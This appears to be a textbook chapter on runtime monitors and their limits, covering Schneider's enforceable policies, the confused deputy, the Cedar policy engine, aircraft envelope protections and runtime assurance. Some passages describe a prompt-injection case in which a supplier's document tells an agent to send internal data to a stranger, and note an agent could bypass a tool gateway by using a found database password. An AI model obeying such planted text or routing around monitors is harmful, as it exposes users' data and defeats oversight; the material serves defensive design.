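### What a monitor can enforce

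Even a monitor that observes every step and never breaks down cannot enforce some rules. The standard result is from *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, which considers monitors that watch a program's steps as they happen and halt the program when it is about to break the rule. These monitors cannot read the program's code in advance and have no information about its later steps.

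He derives three restrictions from this:

- The rule must judge each run by itself, since the monitor sees only the run in progress.
- If a run breaks the rule at some point, no continuation may put that right. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a later remedy.
- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps, because otherwise the monitor never has grounds to act.

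Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Write $\hat P(\sigma)$ for "run $\sigma$ obeys the rule" and $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. The defining condition is

$$\neg\hat P(\sigma) \rightarrow \exists i\;\forall\tau\;\neg\hat P\bigl(\sigma[..i]\,\tau\bigr).$$

If a run breaks a safety property, there is a step $i$ after which every possible continuation $\tau$ breaks it too. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. "Ben never reads the payroll file" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of reading.

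#### A two-state example

A monitor often needs some memory of what has happened. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For a rule that covers only secret files, the monitor has two states:

$$\boxed{\text{clean}} \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{reads a secret file}\;}\; \boxed{\text{has read}}$$

| State | Program reads a secret file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
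|---|---|---|---|
| clean (start) | allow, move to "has read" | allow | allow |
| has read | allow | halt the program | allow |

Suppose a program sends a greeting, reads the menu, reads the payroll file, adds up some figures and tries to send the total. The monitor, which needs only one bit of memory, changes state when the program reads the payroll file and halts the program when it tries to send the total.

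The automaton can block a message only if its definition of "sends a message" covers the way the message is sent. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways of sending, some of them deep inside it, and the designer has to find them all. The designer also has to find every way of reading a file, and somebody must have marked the right files as secret.

The rule is also stricter than its purpose requires. Once the program has read the payroll file, it cannot send even a lunch order. The purpose is to keep secret information from getting out, but that is not a safety property, because a single run cannot show whether information leaked. If a program reads a secret and then sends the word "yes", information has leaked only if a different secret would have changed the message, and the monitor cannot observe what the program would have sent in that case. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore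 enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) refines the two-state rule for language-model agents. It describes FORGE, a monitor outside the model that records which messages and documents may have influenced each proposed action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent also reads a sensitive file. FORGE blocks an email to an outside address if both untrusted material and sensitive data may have influenced it. Anything the agent saw beforehand counts as a possible influence, even if the agent ignored it, so this rule too will sometimes stop a harmless message. The guarantee depends on the monitor intercepting every such action and keeping accurate records of who saw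 what.

#### Rules that halting cannot enforce

No monitor in Schneider's class can enforce the rule "every request is eventually answered." A request that has waited an hour may still be answered in the next minute, so the run never reaches a point where it has definitely broken the rule. Halting the program would not help, because the request would then never be answered.

Adding a deadline produces a safety property, because any violation is detectable when the deadline passes. If the deadline is a number of program steps, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program just before the last step, though this leaves the request unfulfilled. If the deadline is in seconds, the rule is still a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it because time passes whether or not the program is running.

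This kind of enforcement prevents further violations by halting the program, so it suits systems that can stop safely, such as the goods lift, but not Ariane 5.

The later paper *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can hold back a program's actions and insert their own, as well as watch and halt the program. The monitor's output must always obey the rule, and if a run already obeyed the rule, the monitor must preserve its meaning. The second condition excludes the trivial monitor that blocks everything.

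A halting monitor cannot enforce the rule that a log entry must eventually follow every payment, because the entry does not exist yet when the payment is made. An editing monitor can hold the payment back until the program writes the entry, and then release both. If the program never writes the entry, the payment never goes through. Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties.

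Some rules still cannot be enforced. A monitor could refuse a request that the program has neglected, but it cannot supply a correct answer that it does not have. If it steps in too early, it changes a run in which the program would have answered properly a little later. Holding back an action works only if the program can continue without seeing the action's result.

### How correct checks still fail

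A check can apply its list faithfully every time and still let through something that nobody wanted.

#### Permission that is too broad

The simplest way is for the list to permit too much. A program that copies files for backup needs to read them, but an administrator in a hurry may give it the right to read, write and delete. If an error in the program later makes it delete a directory, the kernel looks up the permission, finds it and allows the deletion. (A token that permitted far more than its task needed played this part in the deletion of PocketOS's database, told later.)

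Even careful people can grant overly broad permissions. Schneider observes that operating systems deal with files and devices, while people's intentions concern invoices or customers, so a permission written in the system's terms often only approximates the intended one. Permissions can also widen after they are set, because someone who can change an access list can add their own name. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether O'Hara can read a file, one has to check whether O'Hara's name is on the list, then whether O'Hara can change the list, then whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on.

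#### The confused deputy

Permissions that are each reasonable can cause trouble when combined. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software designer Norm Hardy, describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy calls it a nearly true story.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, where it kept a file of statistics on which language features people used, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file, so the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

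The customer didn't have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission to carry out the customer's request. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

He goes through the obvious remedies. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The compiler's code had been correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Tymshare then let programs choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

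Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. The compiler would write the output to the file the customer's capability identified, and would not need to look up names or permissions.

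Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that ticket systems and list systems are fundamentally different, not just two ways of writing down the same access matrix, by row or by column. They also formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

The agent with the supplier's document is in the same position as the compiler. It holds its user's permissions and takes suggestions from a stranger's text. Capabilities would probably help the agent less than they helped the compiler. The compiler's code fixes which ticket goes with which task, but a language model chooses among its tickets each time, and the stranger's text can influence that choice.

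#### A state that changes between check and use

A check can be correct when it runs but out of date by the time the program acts. Suppose an account holds 100 euros and two programs each try to withdraw 80. Both check the balance before either withdraws, so both find enough money. Both then withdraw, leaving the account 60 euros overdrawn.

Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a slower version of this problem. To save time, a system may reuse the result of an earlier access check. If the owner withdraws a user's permission while the user has the file open, that result is out of date. Cutting the user off at once may disrupt the work, but letting it continue may be unacceptable if the owner has just noticed that the file is sensitive. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism towards any design that reuses results to save time, and say that such a design must update its stored results whenever permissions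 change.

For the bank account, the remedy is to make the check and the withdrawal a single step that nothing can interrupt. The railway lever frame instead keeps the points locked while the signal is clear, so their position cannot change while a train relies on it. The Therac-25 used neither method at Tyler, where the operator corrected her entry after part of the program had already read it.

### Cedar: a decision procedure with proofs

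For protecting a database, Baracaldo recommends writing the rules in a formal policy language and having an engine apply them at points that nobody can circumvent. Cedar is such a language, with an engine to evaluate it. Amazon Web Services released it as open-source software in 2023. A program sends the engine a request that names who wants to do what to which object, along with any other facts the rules need, and the engine answers "allow" or "deny". Two rules might read:

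```
permit (principal == User::"ana",
        action == Action::"send",
        resource == Mailbox::"accounts");

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { context.hasReadSecret };
```

Suppose one rule permits Ana to send messages to the accounts mailbox, and another forbids anyone to send anything after reading a secret file. The policy language Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a single applicable "forbid" overrides any number of "permits", so Ana can't send messages to the mailbox after she reads a secret file.

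Amazon's engineers wrote a compact model of the engine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that the model allows a request only if some rule permits it and none forbids it, and that the order of the rules does not affect the decision.

Another proof concerns the validator, a program that checks rules before anybody uses them. Cedar skips a rule that causes an error during evaluation, so if the skipped rule is a "forbid", the request may go through (fail-open behaviour). The engineers proved that rules which pass the validator cannot cause certain kinds of error, such as comparing a number with a name, as long as the requests have the declared form. A few kinds of error remain possible, including arithmetic that exceeds the largest number Cedar can store.

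These proofs are about the model. Customers run a separate engine, written in Rust for speed, and the engineers only test whether it agrees with the model. They generate millions of random rules and requests, run both programs on them and compare the answers. They report that the proofs exposed 4 errors in the validator and that random testing exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar, which is a good argument for doing both. But random tests are best at finding differences that occur often. They could miss a difference that appears in one request in a billion, and an adversary could look for it.

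Cedar only decides whether to allow each request, and other components must supply the rest of the monitor. It keeps no memory between requests, so in the example another program must run the two-state automaton and report accurately whether anybody has read a secret file. The proofs also do not show that the rules express what their author meant.

In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that applies Cedar to language-model agents, as part of its AgentCore platform. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each tool call and submits it to the Cedar engine, and the call goes ahead only if the engine returns "allow". The model has no part in the decision, so a hidden instruction in a document may change what the agent requests but not what the rules permit. Customers can describe a rule in plain English and have the service translate it into Cedar, but someone still has to check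 that the translation is accurate. Cedar evaluates only the calls that pass through the gateway, so it cannot block an agent that finds a database password in a file and connects to the database directly.

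## Aircraft protections: fixed rules acting on false measurements

Just as Cedar's decisions depend on facts supplied by other programs, an airliner's automatic protections depend on its sensors. A false measurement can make a protection dangerous even when it works as designed.

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft's pitch, bank, angle of attack and some other quantities within set limits, whatever the pilot commands. This is called flight envelope protection.

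The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and lift falls away. This is a stall, and the way out of it is to lower the nose. If $\alpha$ is the angle of attack and $\alpha_{\max}$ the limit, the protective rule is

$$\alpha > \alpha_{\max} \rightarrow \text{elevators move nose-down},$$

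where the elevators are the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus gives its fly-by-wire aircraft hard limits. A pilot who holds an A330's sidestick fully to one side can bank no further than 67°, and one who pulls it fully back gets about as much lift as the wing can provide without stalling. Boeing uses soft limits on aircraft such as the 777. Past about 35° of bank, the control wheel resists, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

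The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Pilots under stress can also break an aircraft. In November 2001 the first officer of American Airlines flight 587 reacted to another aircraft's wake by repeatedly applying full rudder. The tail fin broke off, and 265 people died.

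Boeing's approach rests on the argument that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may have to choose between damaging the aircraft and losing it. In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet above the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed for, and everyone survived. A hard load limit might have prevented that recovery, but a hard bank limit might have prevented the roll that started the dive.

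Airbus's limits apply only while the computers have enough working equipment. In "normal law" the A330 has all its protections. After certain failures the computers switch to "alternate law", which lacks the usual stall protection, and after further failures to "direct law", which has no protections. Pilots can force the computers into a less protected law by switching equipment off, but that takes time.

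### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated what happened for more than three years, and its report *In-flight upset* (2011) summarises the findings.

The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units. Each collected measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack from its own sensors and passed them to the flight computers and the pilots' displays. One unit began sending false values in short bursts, or spikes, at 12:40:26 local time, while the aircraft was at 37,000 feet in clear weather. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over.

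During the next two minutes the crew heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, all false. The captain saw the airspeed and altitude fluctuating on his own display but not on the others, so he used the others to fly.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second, but the computers' command overrode his input for roughly 1.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° below the horizon and lost 690 feet before he brought it back up. Loose objects in the cabin and most of the people without seat belts were thrown towards the ceiling. At 12:45:08 the nose dropped again, less violently. The aircraft lost 400 feet, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

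The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first drop. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

### How the spikes got past the filter

For most measurements, the A330's flight computers used the median of the three units' values, which discards a single outlying reading. Airbus did not use the median for angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 could both give the same wrong value, and the median would then be wrong too.

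This was more than a theoretical worry. On a test flight in December 1991, an A340, which shares the A330's control system, rejected its correct sensor for this reason. Airbus then rewrote the algorithm. As the ATSB describes it, the final version worked like this:

1. Normally, the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.
2. If either sensor differed from the median of all three by more than a threshold, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
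3. If the difference lasted longer than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting the change. Then step 1 resumed.

Step 3 rejected a reading that jumped and stayed wrong. A single short spike ended before step 4. But if a second short spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, step 4 accepted it, because neither spike had lasted long enough to be rejected.

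Before the first drop, the true angle of attack was about 2.3°, a normal value for cruising flight, and the spikes from sensor 1 read 50.6°. The computers therefore used

$$\frac{50.6^\circ + 2.3^\circ}{2} \approx 26^\circ .$$

If the angle of attack had really been 26°, the wing would have been far into a stall, and pushing the nose down would have been right. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and a related function, which counteracts the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and high angle of attack, added another 6°. The 10° total matches the movement on the flight recorder, and Airbus reproduced it in simulation with a second spike lasting about 0.4 seconds. The limit on the rate of change, meant to soften false readings, let the false 26° decline only gradually, so the pitch-down command outlasted the spike by more than a second.

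Sensors 2 and 3 both read about 2.3°, so taking the median, as Airbus did for other measurements, would have given about 2.3° and excluded the spike. The algorithm failed to filter it out because Airbus had designed it to handle a different kind of false reading.

The backups did not help either. Each of the three main flight computers had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams. This guards against coding errors, but not against flaws in the specification, which both teams shared. The channels disagreed during the first drop, but only because they had sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. The first computer then gave up control of the elevators, but the one in charge at the second drop used the same algorithm. Ariane 5's standby unit did not help for much the same reason.

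Nobody established why the data unit malfunctioned. It seems to have mislabelled the value of another measurement as angle of attack. It marked its position and movement data as invalid, but most of the false air data as valid. The ATSB considered software errors, heat and radio interference unlikely causes, and did not have enough evidence to determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip. Units of this model had failed in this way only three times in 128 million hours of operation. One of those failures, in September 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft, but the aircraft did not drop.

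### The hazard Airbus had already listed

Airbus's safety assessment of the early 1990s included a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. Airbus classed this as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", which meant it should occur less than once in $10^7$ flight hours. Airbus set a stricter target of once in $10^9$.

The assessment found that a false angle of attack could produce such a command only if two data units gave similar wrong values at once. Airbus calculated from the makers' failure rates that this would be rare enough to meet its target. It had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but only a few at a time, and the unit's maker had not identified a fault that would produce a long series of them. The ATSB (2011) treats the incomplete analysis of frequent spikes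 as a separate safety issue.

The A330 and A340 had flown a little over 28 million hours with one such accident, a rate of about $3.6\times10^{-8}$ per hour. The ATSB points out that this is within the required range. It is about 36 times Airbus's own target. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $10^{-9}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, so we can't tell from this record whether the design met the official limit, let alone the target.

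Like AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25, the calculation covered hardware failures but not a design error. But Airbus had limited what a wrong command could do. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had exceeded the limit for two seconds. Since the computers rejected a unit whose reading stayed wrong for more than one second, spikes from one unit could not trigger the protection there. In simulated approaches just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude.

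Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both parts of a data unit if it showed the same fault. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus later changed the software. The new version removes the 1.2-second hold and checks more closely whether the three sensors agree. If a unit's readings keep jumping, the software rejects that unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

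### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the aircraft's trim system, intended to improve pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. When pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

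The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it acted again if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor kept giving falsely high readings from soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020.

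The false readings on the Qantas flight ended within a second, and the protections could move the elevators by no more than about 10°. On the 737 MAX the false readings persisted, and the stabiliser stayed where each activation left it unless the pilots trimmed it back. Repeated activations could therefore move it too far for the pilots to counteract by pulling on the control column.

The crews could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They appear to have restored the power, after which MCAS activated again.

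A document on the US Senate commerce committee's website, *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, counts six design issues from the FAA's review, three of which concern MCAS alone. The redesign dealt with those three as follows:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | reads one sensor | compares both, and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much |
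| Number of activations | repeats while the reading is high | acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Pilot's power to overrule | repeated activations can exceed what the control column can counter | pilots can always control the pitch with the column alone |

AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) also describes a new cockpit alert for a faulty sensor. Operators had to test the angle-of-attack sensors and make a check flight before returning each aircraft to service, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

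### When the reading is wrong

The stall rule refers to the angle of attack, but a computer has only a reading of it. If $\hat\alpha$ is the reading, the rule that the mechanism actually enforces is

$$\hat\alpha > \alpha_{\max} \rightarrow \text{elevators move nose-down}.$$

An enforced rule acts on a false reading just as it acts on a true one. The captain of flight 72 pulled back on his stick without effect because the designers had built the protection to override a pilot who pulls back during a real stall. He had already compared his display with the others and stopped trusting it. His judgment, which was only a tendency, handled the false data better than the enforced rule did.

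Rare false readings matter because real stalls are rare as well. If real demands for a protection occur at a rate $d$ and false readings trigger it at a rate $f$, the false share of its activations is

$$\frac{f}{f+d}.$$

Suppose real demands occur once in a million flight hours and false ones once in 10 million (both figures are invented). Then about 9% of activations are false. If better training makes real demands ten times rarer, half of all activations are false, even though the sensors are as good as before.

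A track circuit avoids much of this problem because its expected failures give an "occupied" reading, which stops the train, and stopping is usually harmless. The stall rule has no equally safe default, because lowering the nose is right in a stall but dangerous near the ground. Each remedy for false readings therefore gives up some protection against real stalls.

#### Independent sensors

As with trips in process plants, requiring two sensors to agree prevents most false activations but lets one faulty sensor disable the protection. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote can still fail if the same cause affects two sensors. In November 2014, an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich lost about 4,000 feet after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position and outvoted the third.

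Switching a protection off can also be fatal. In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The airspeed readings conflicted, so the computers changed to alternate law. This was reasonable given the sensor data, but it removed the aircraft's usual stall protection. One of the pilots then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

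#### Plausibility checks

No airliner in steady cruise goes from an angle of attack of 2° to 50° and back within a second, so a program can discard such a reading. But it needs time to distinguish a fault from a real change, and it has to use another value in the meantime. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds as the longest an aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the algorithm had to accept a new one at that point. A longer hold would have filtered out more spikes but delayed the response to a real stall. The two-second wait below 500 feet also delays that response, where the aircraft has the least height in which to recover.

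#### Limited authority

Limiting a protection to small or single movements of the controls reduces the harm it does when its sensor reading is false, but also the help it gives when the reading is true. If an aircraft with the redesigned MCAS needs a stronger nose-down push than one activation provides, the pilot has to supply it. Boeing could accept this because MCAS was meant to improve handling and pilots could fly without it. Designers have less room to limit a protection that they rely on to save the aircraft.

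#### Human override

An override helps little if the pilot cannot diagnose the fault and act before the harm is done. Soft limits would probably have helped only a little on flight 72. By the time the captain pulled back, about a second after the nose began to drop, the elevators had already reached their furthest position. With soft limits he would have regained control perhaps a second earlier, when many people were already out of their seats. The 737 MAX had an override, but to use it in time the crews had to recognise the fault among several alarms and then physically move the stabiliser back.

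Giving the pilot final authority also means accepting the pilot's mistakes, as on flights 587 and 447. Designers can instead delay the intervention until the pilot has almost no chance to act, as automatic ground collision avoidance does in fighter aircraft, but then even a small measurement error can make it too late. For airliners, the choice between hard and soft limits depends largely on whether false readings or wrong pilot commands are more common. This can change during a flight. A wrong command is usually the greater danger while three sensors agree, but once they disagree, the pilot's judgment is worth more, provided the pilot knows which protections have been lost.

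## Fixed monitors around controllers that cannot be proved safe

Automatic ground collision avoidance takes over from a fighter pilot only at the last moment, and engineers can use the same arrangement when a program is in control. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules, may drive or fly very well, but usually nobody can prove that it will never do something dangerous. So engineers leave it in charge and add a simple monitor and a simple backup controller, both of which they can verify. The monitor detects when the system is about to become unsafe, and the backup controller then takes over.

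This is called runtime assurance, because the check happens while the system is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that people in different fields invented the idea independently, so it also goes by names such as sandboxing, safety filtering and emergency braking.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

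In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can prove nothing about a fast one. The fast program runs first, but it may only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete any. A checker then reads through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that even a person could do the fast sorting.

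Sorting is a convenient case because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. There is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks the weaker condition that the backup could still recover the system after the command. The monitor rejects any command from the complex controller that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest, even poor ones.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

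The argument works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, and if both always run in time. The first condition is the requirement that the governed system cannot alter the mechanism.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot towards a wall. The monitor has to check whether the robot can still stop in time, not just whether it has hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but inevitably will.

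Let $v$ be the robot's speed, $t$ the reaction time between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes act, and $a$ the braking deceleration. During the reaction time the robot covers $vt$. Braking then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/2a$. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, the monitor must act while

$$d > vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

still holds. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.4 metres to react and 1 metre to brake, or 1.4 metres in all. At twice the speed it needs 4.8 metres, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

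The deceleration is the least certain of these figures because it depends on the load, the brakes and the floor. The table shows what happens at 2 metres per second if the monitor is set for a deceleration of 2 m/s², and so brakes at 1.4 metres, but the robot decelerates more slowly than that.

| Actual deceleration | Distance needed | Speed at the wall if the monitor acts at 1.4 m |
|---|---|---|
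| 2 m/s² | 1.40 m | 0 (just stops) |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.73 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 2.40 m | 1.4 m/s |

With a quarter less braking than expected, the robot hits the wall at half its original speed. The designer therefore has to use the lowest deceleration the robot might have, $a_{\min}$, and also allow for the largest error $\varepsilon$ in the measured distance $\hat d$:

$$\hat d - \varepsilon > vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}} .$$

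With $a_{\min}=1$ m/s² and an error of up to 10 centimetres, the monitor has to act 2.5 metres from the wall instead of 1.4, and on a good floor the robot will stop more than a metre short. The wider margin also slows the robot's work. Half a metre from a shelf, ignoring measurement error, the robot could travel at 1.07 metres per second under the first braking assumption but only 0.82 under the second.

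Even the cautious version fails if somebody spills oil on the floor and the deceleration drops below $a_{\min}$. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make this point about Simplex in general. Simplex deals well with software failures, but a physical failure can change how the system moves, so the original monitor and backup may no longer suit it.

#### Why the proof leaves out the learned controller

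A monitor that checks ten times a second has another problem. At 2 metres per second, the robot covers 20 centimetres between checks, so it could pass the limit before the monitor looks again. Hobbs and colleagues solve this by having the monitor look one step ahead. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the robot can still stop, and let $F(x,u)$ be the state that command $u$ produces from state $x$ by the next check. The monitor passes the controller's command $u$ only if $F(x,u)$ is in $S$, and otherwise it applies the backup command $u_b$, which is to brake. Two facts then have to be proved:

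$$x_0 \in S \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \in S \rightarrow F(x,u_b) \in S .$$

The robot starts in a state from which it can stop, and braking always keeps it in such states. It therefore stays in $S$ forever, by the same kind of induction that SafeCap uses for railway interlockings. The proof doesn't refer to the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof.

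For the robot, a formula describes $S$. For more complicated machines, the monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the given state and check whether it ends safely. This requires a safe state for the manoeuvre to end in, such as standing still for a robot or circling in clear air for an aeroplane.

Instruments can directly measure the distance and speed that the robot's rule depends on, though they can give false readings, as on Qantas flight 72. A rule about school buses is harder to monitor because a learned system must first recognise the bus.

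### A standard for aircraft

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this design into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The American standards organisation ASTM published the first version in 2017. The standard calls the unproven part the "complex function", which can be a machine-learning program or a commercial product whose source code the aircraft's builder cannot get.

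Four parts besides the complex function must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands. An input manager checks the incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor determines which function should be in control, a switch gives that function control, and a recovery function serves as the backup. The complex function does not have to meet this level, and manufacturers can update it after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

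F3269 distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the robot, the bound is the wall and the threshold is the stopping distance. Crossing the threshold is part of normal operation, but crossing a bound means the runtime assurance has failed. The guarantee applies only when the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it.

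The monitor may return control once the complex function behaves acceptably. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, control can switch repeatedly between that function and the backup, which wears out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. To prevent this, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the backup can keep control until a separate release condition holds, or the monitor can change the complex function's commands gradually, by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

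ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. Its appendices contain several worked examples. The first is a ground collision avoidance system, and another is an autopilot based on machine learning.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes it as the product of nearly three decades of research by the company, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The complex controller here is a human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or fail to notice high ground ahead.

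Hobbs and colleagues explain that the F-16's system has only one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. While the pilot flies, a computer predicts the path the aircraft would take if this manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map whose heights are raised by a safety buffer. If the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

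The designers wanted the monitor to act later than an alert pilot would. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment at which starting a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. They expected that an attentive pilot would not find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began within that time.

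#### Why preventing collisions comes last

The system's requirements, in order of precedence, are: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. To do no harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it relies on has failed. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can switch it off.

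Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably cause pilots to turn it off. A false recovery can also be dangerous. With a faulty navigation signal, the system could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it checks its inputs.

Auto GCAS is therefore fail-open by the definitions used for the lift. If its equipment fails, the aircraft keeps flying without protection, and the pilot it monitors is allowed to turn it off. This is reasonable as long as a competent pilot is normally in control and the system handles the rare lapse. An aircraft flown by an unproven program would need a different arrangement, because if the monitor failed, nobody would be left to steer the aircraft away from the ground.

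#### The record in service

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed "two recover" three times. The system took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

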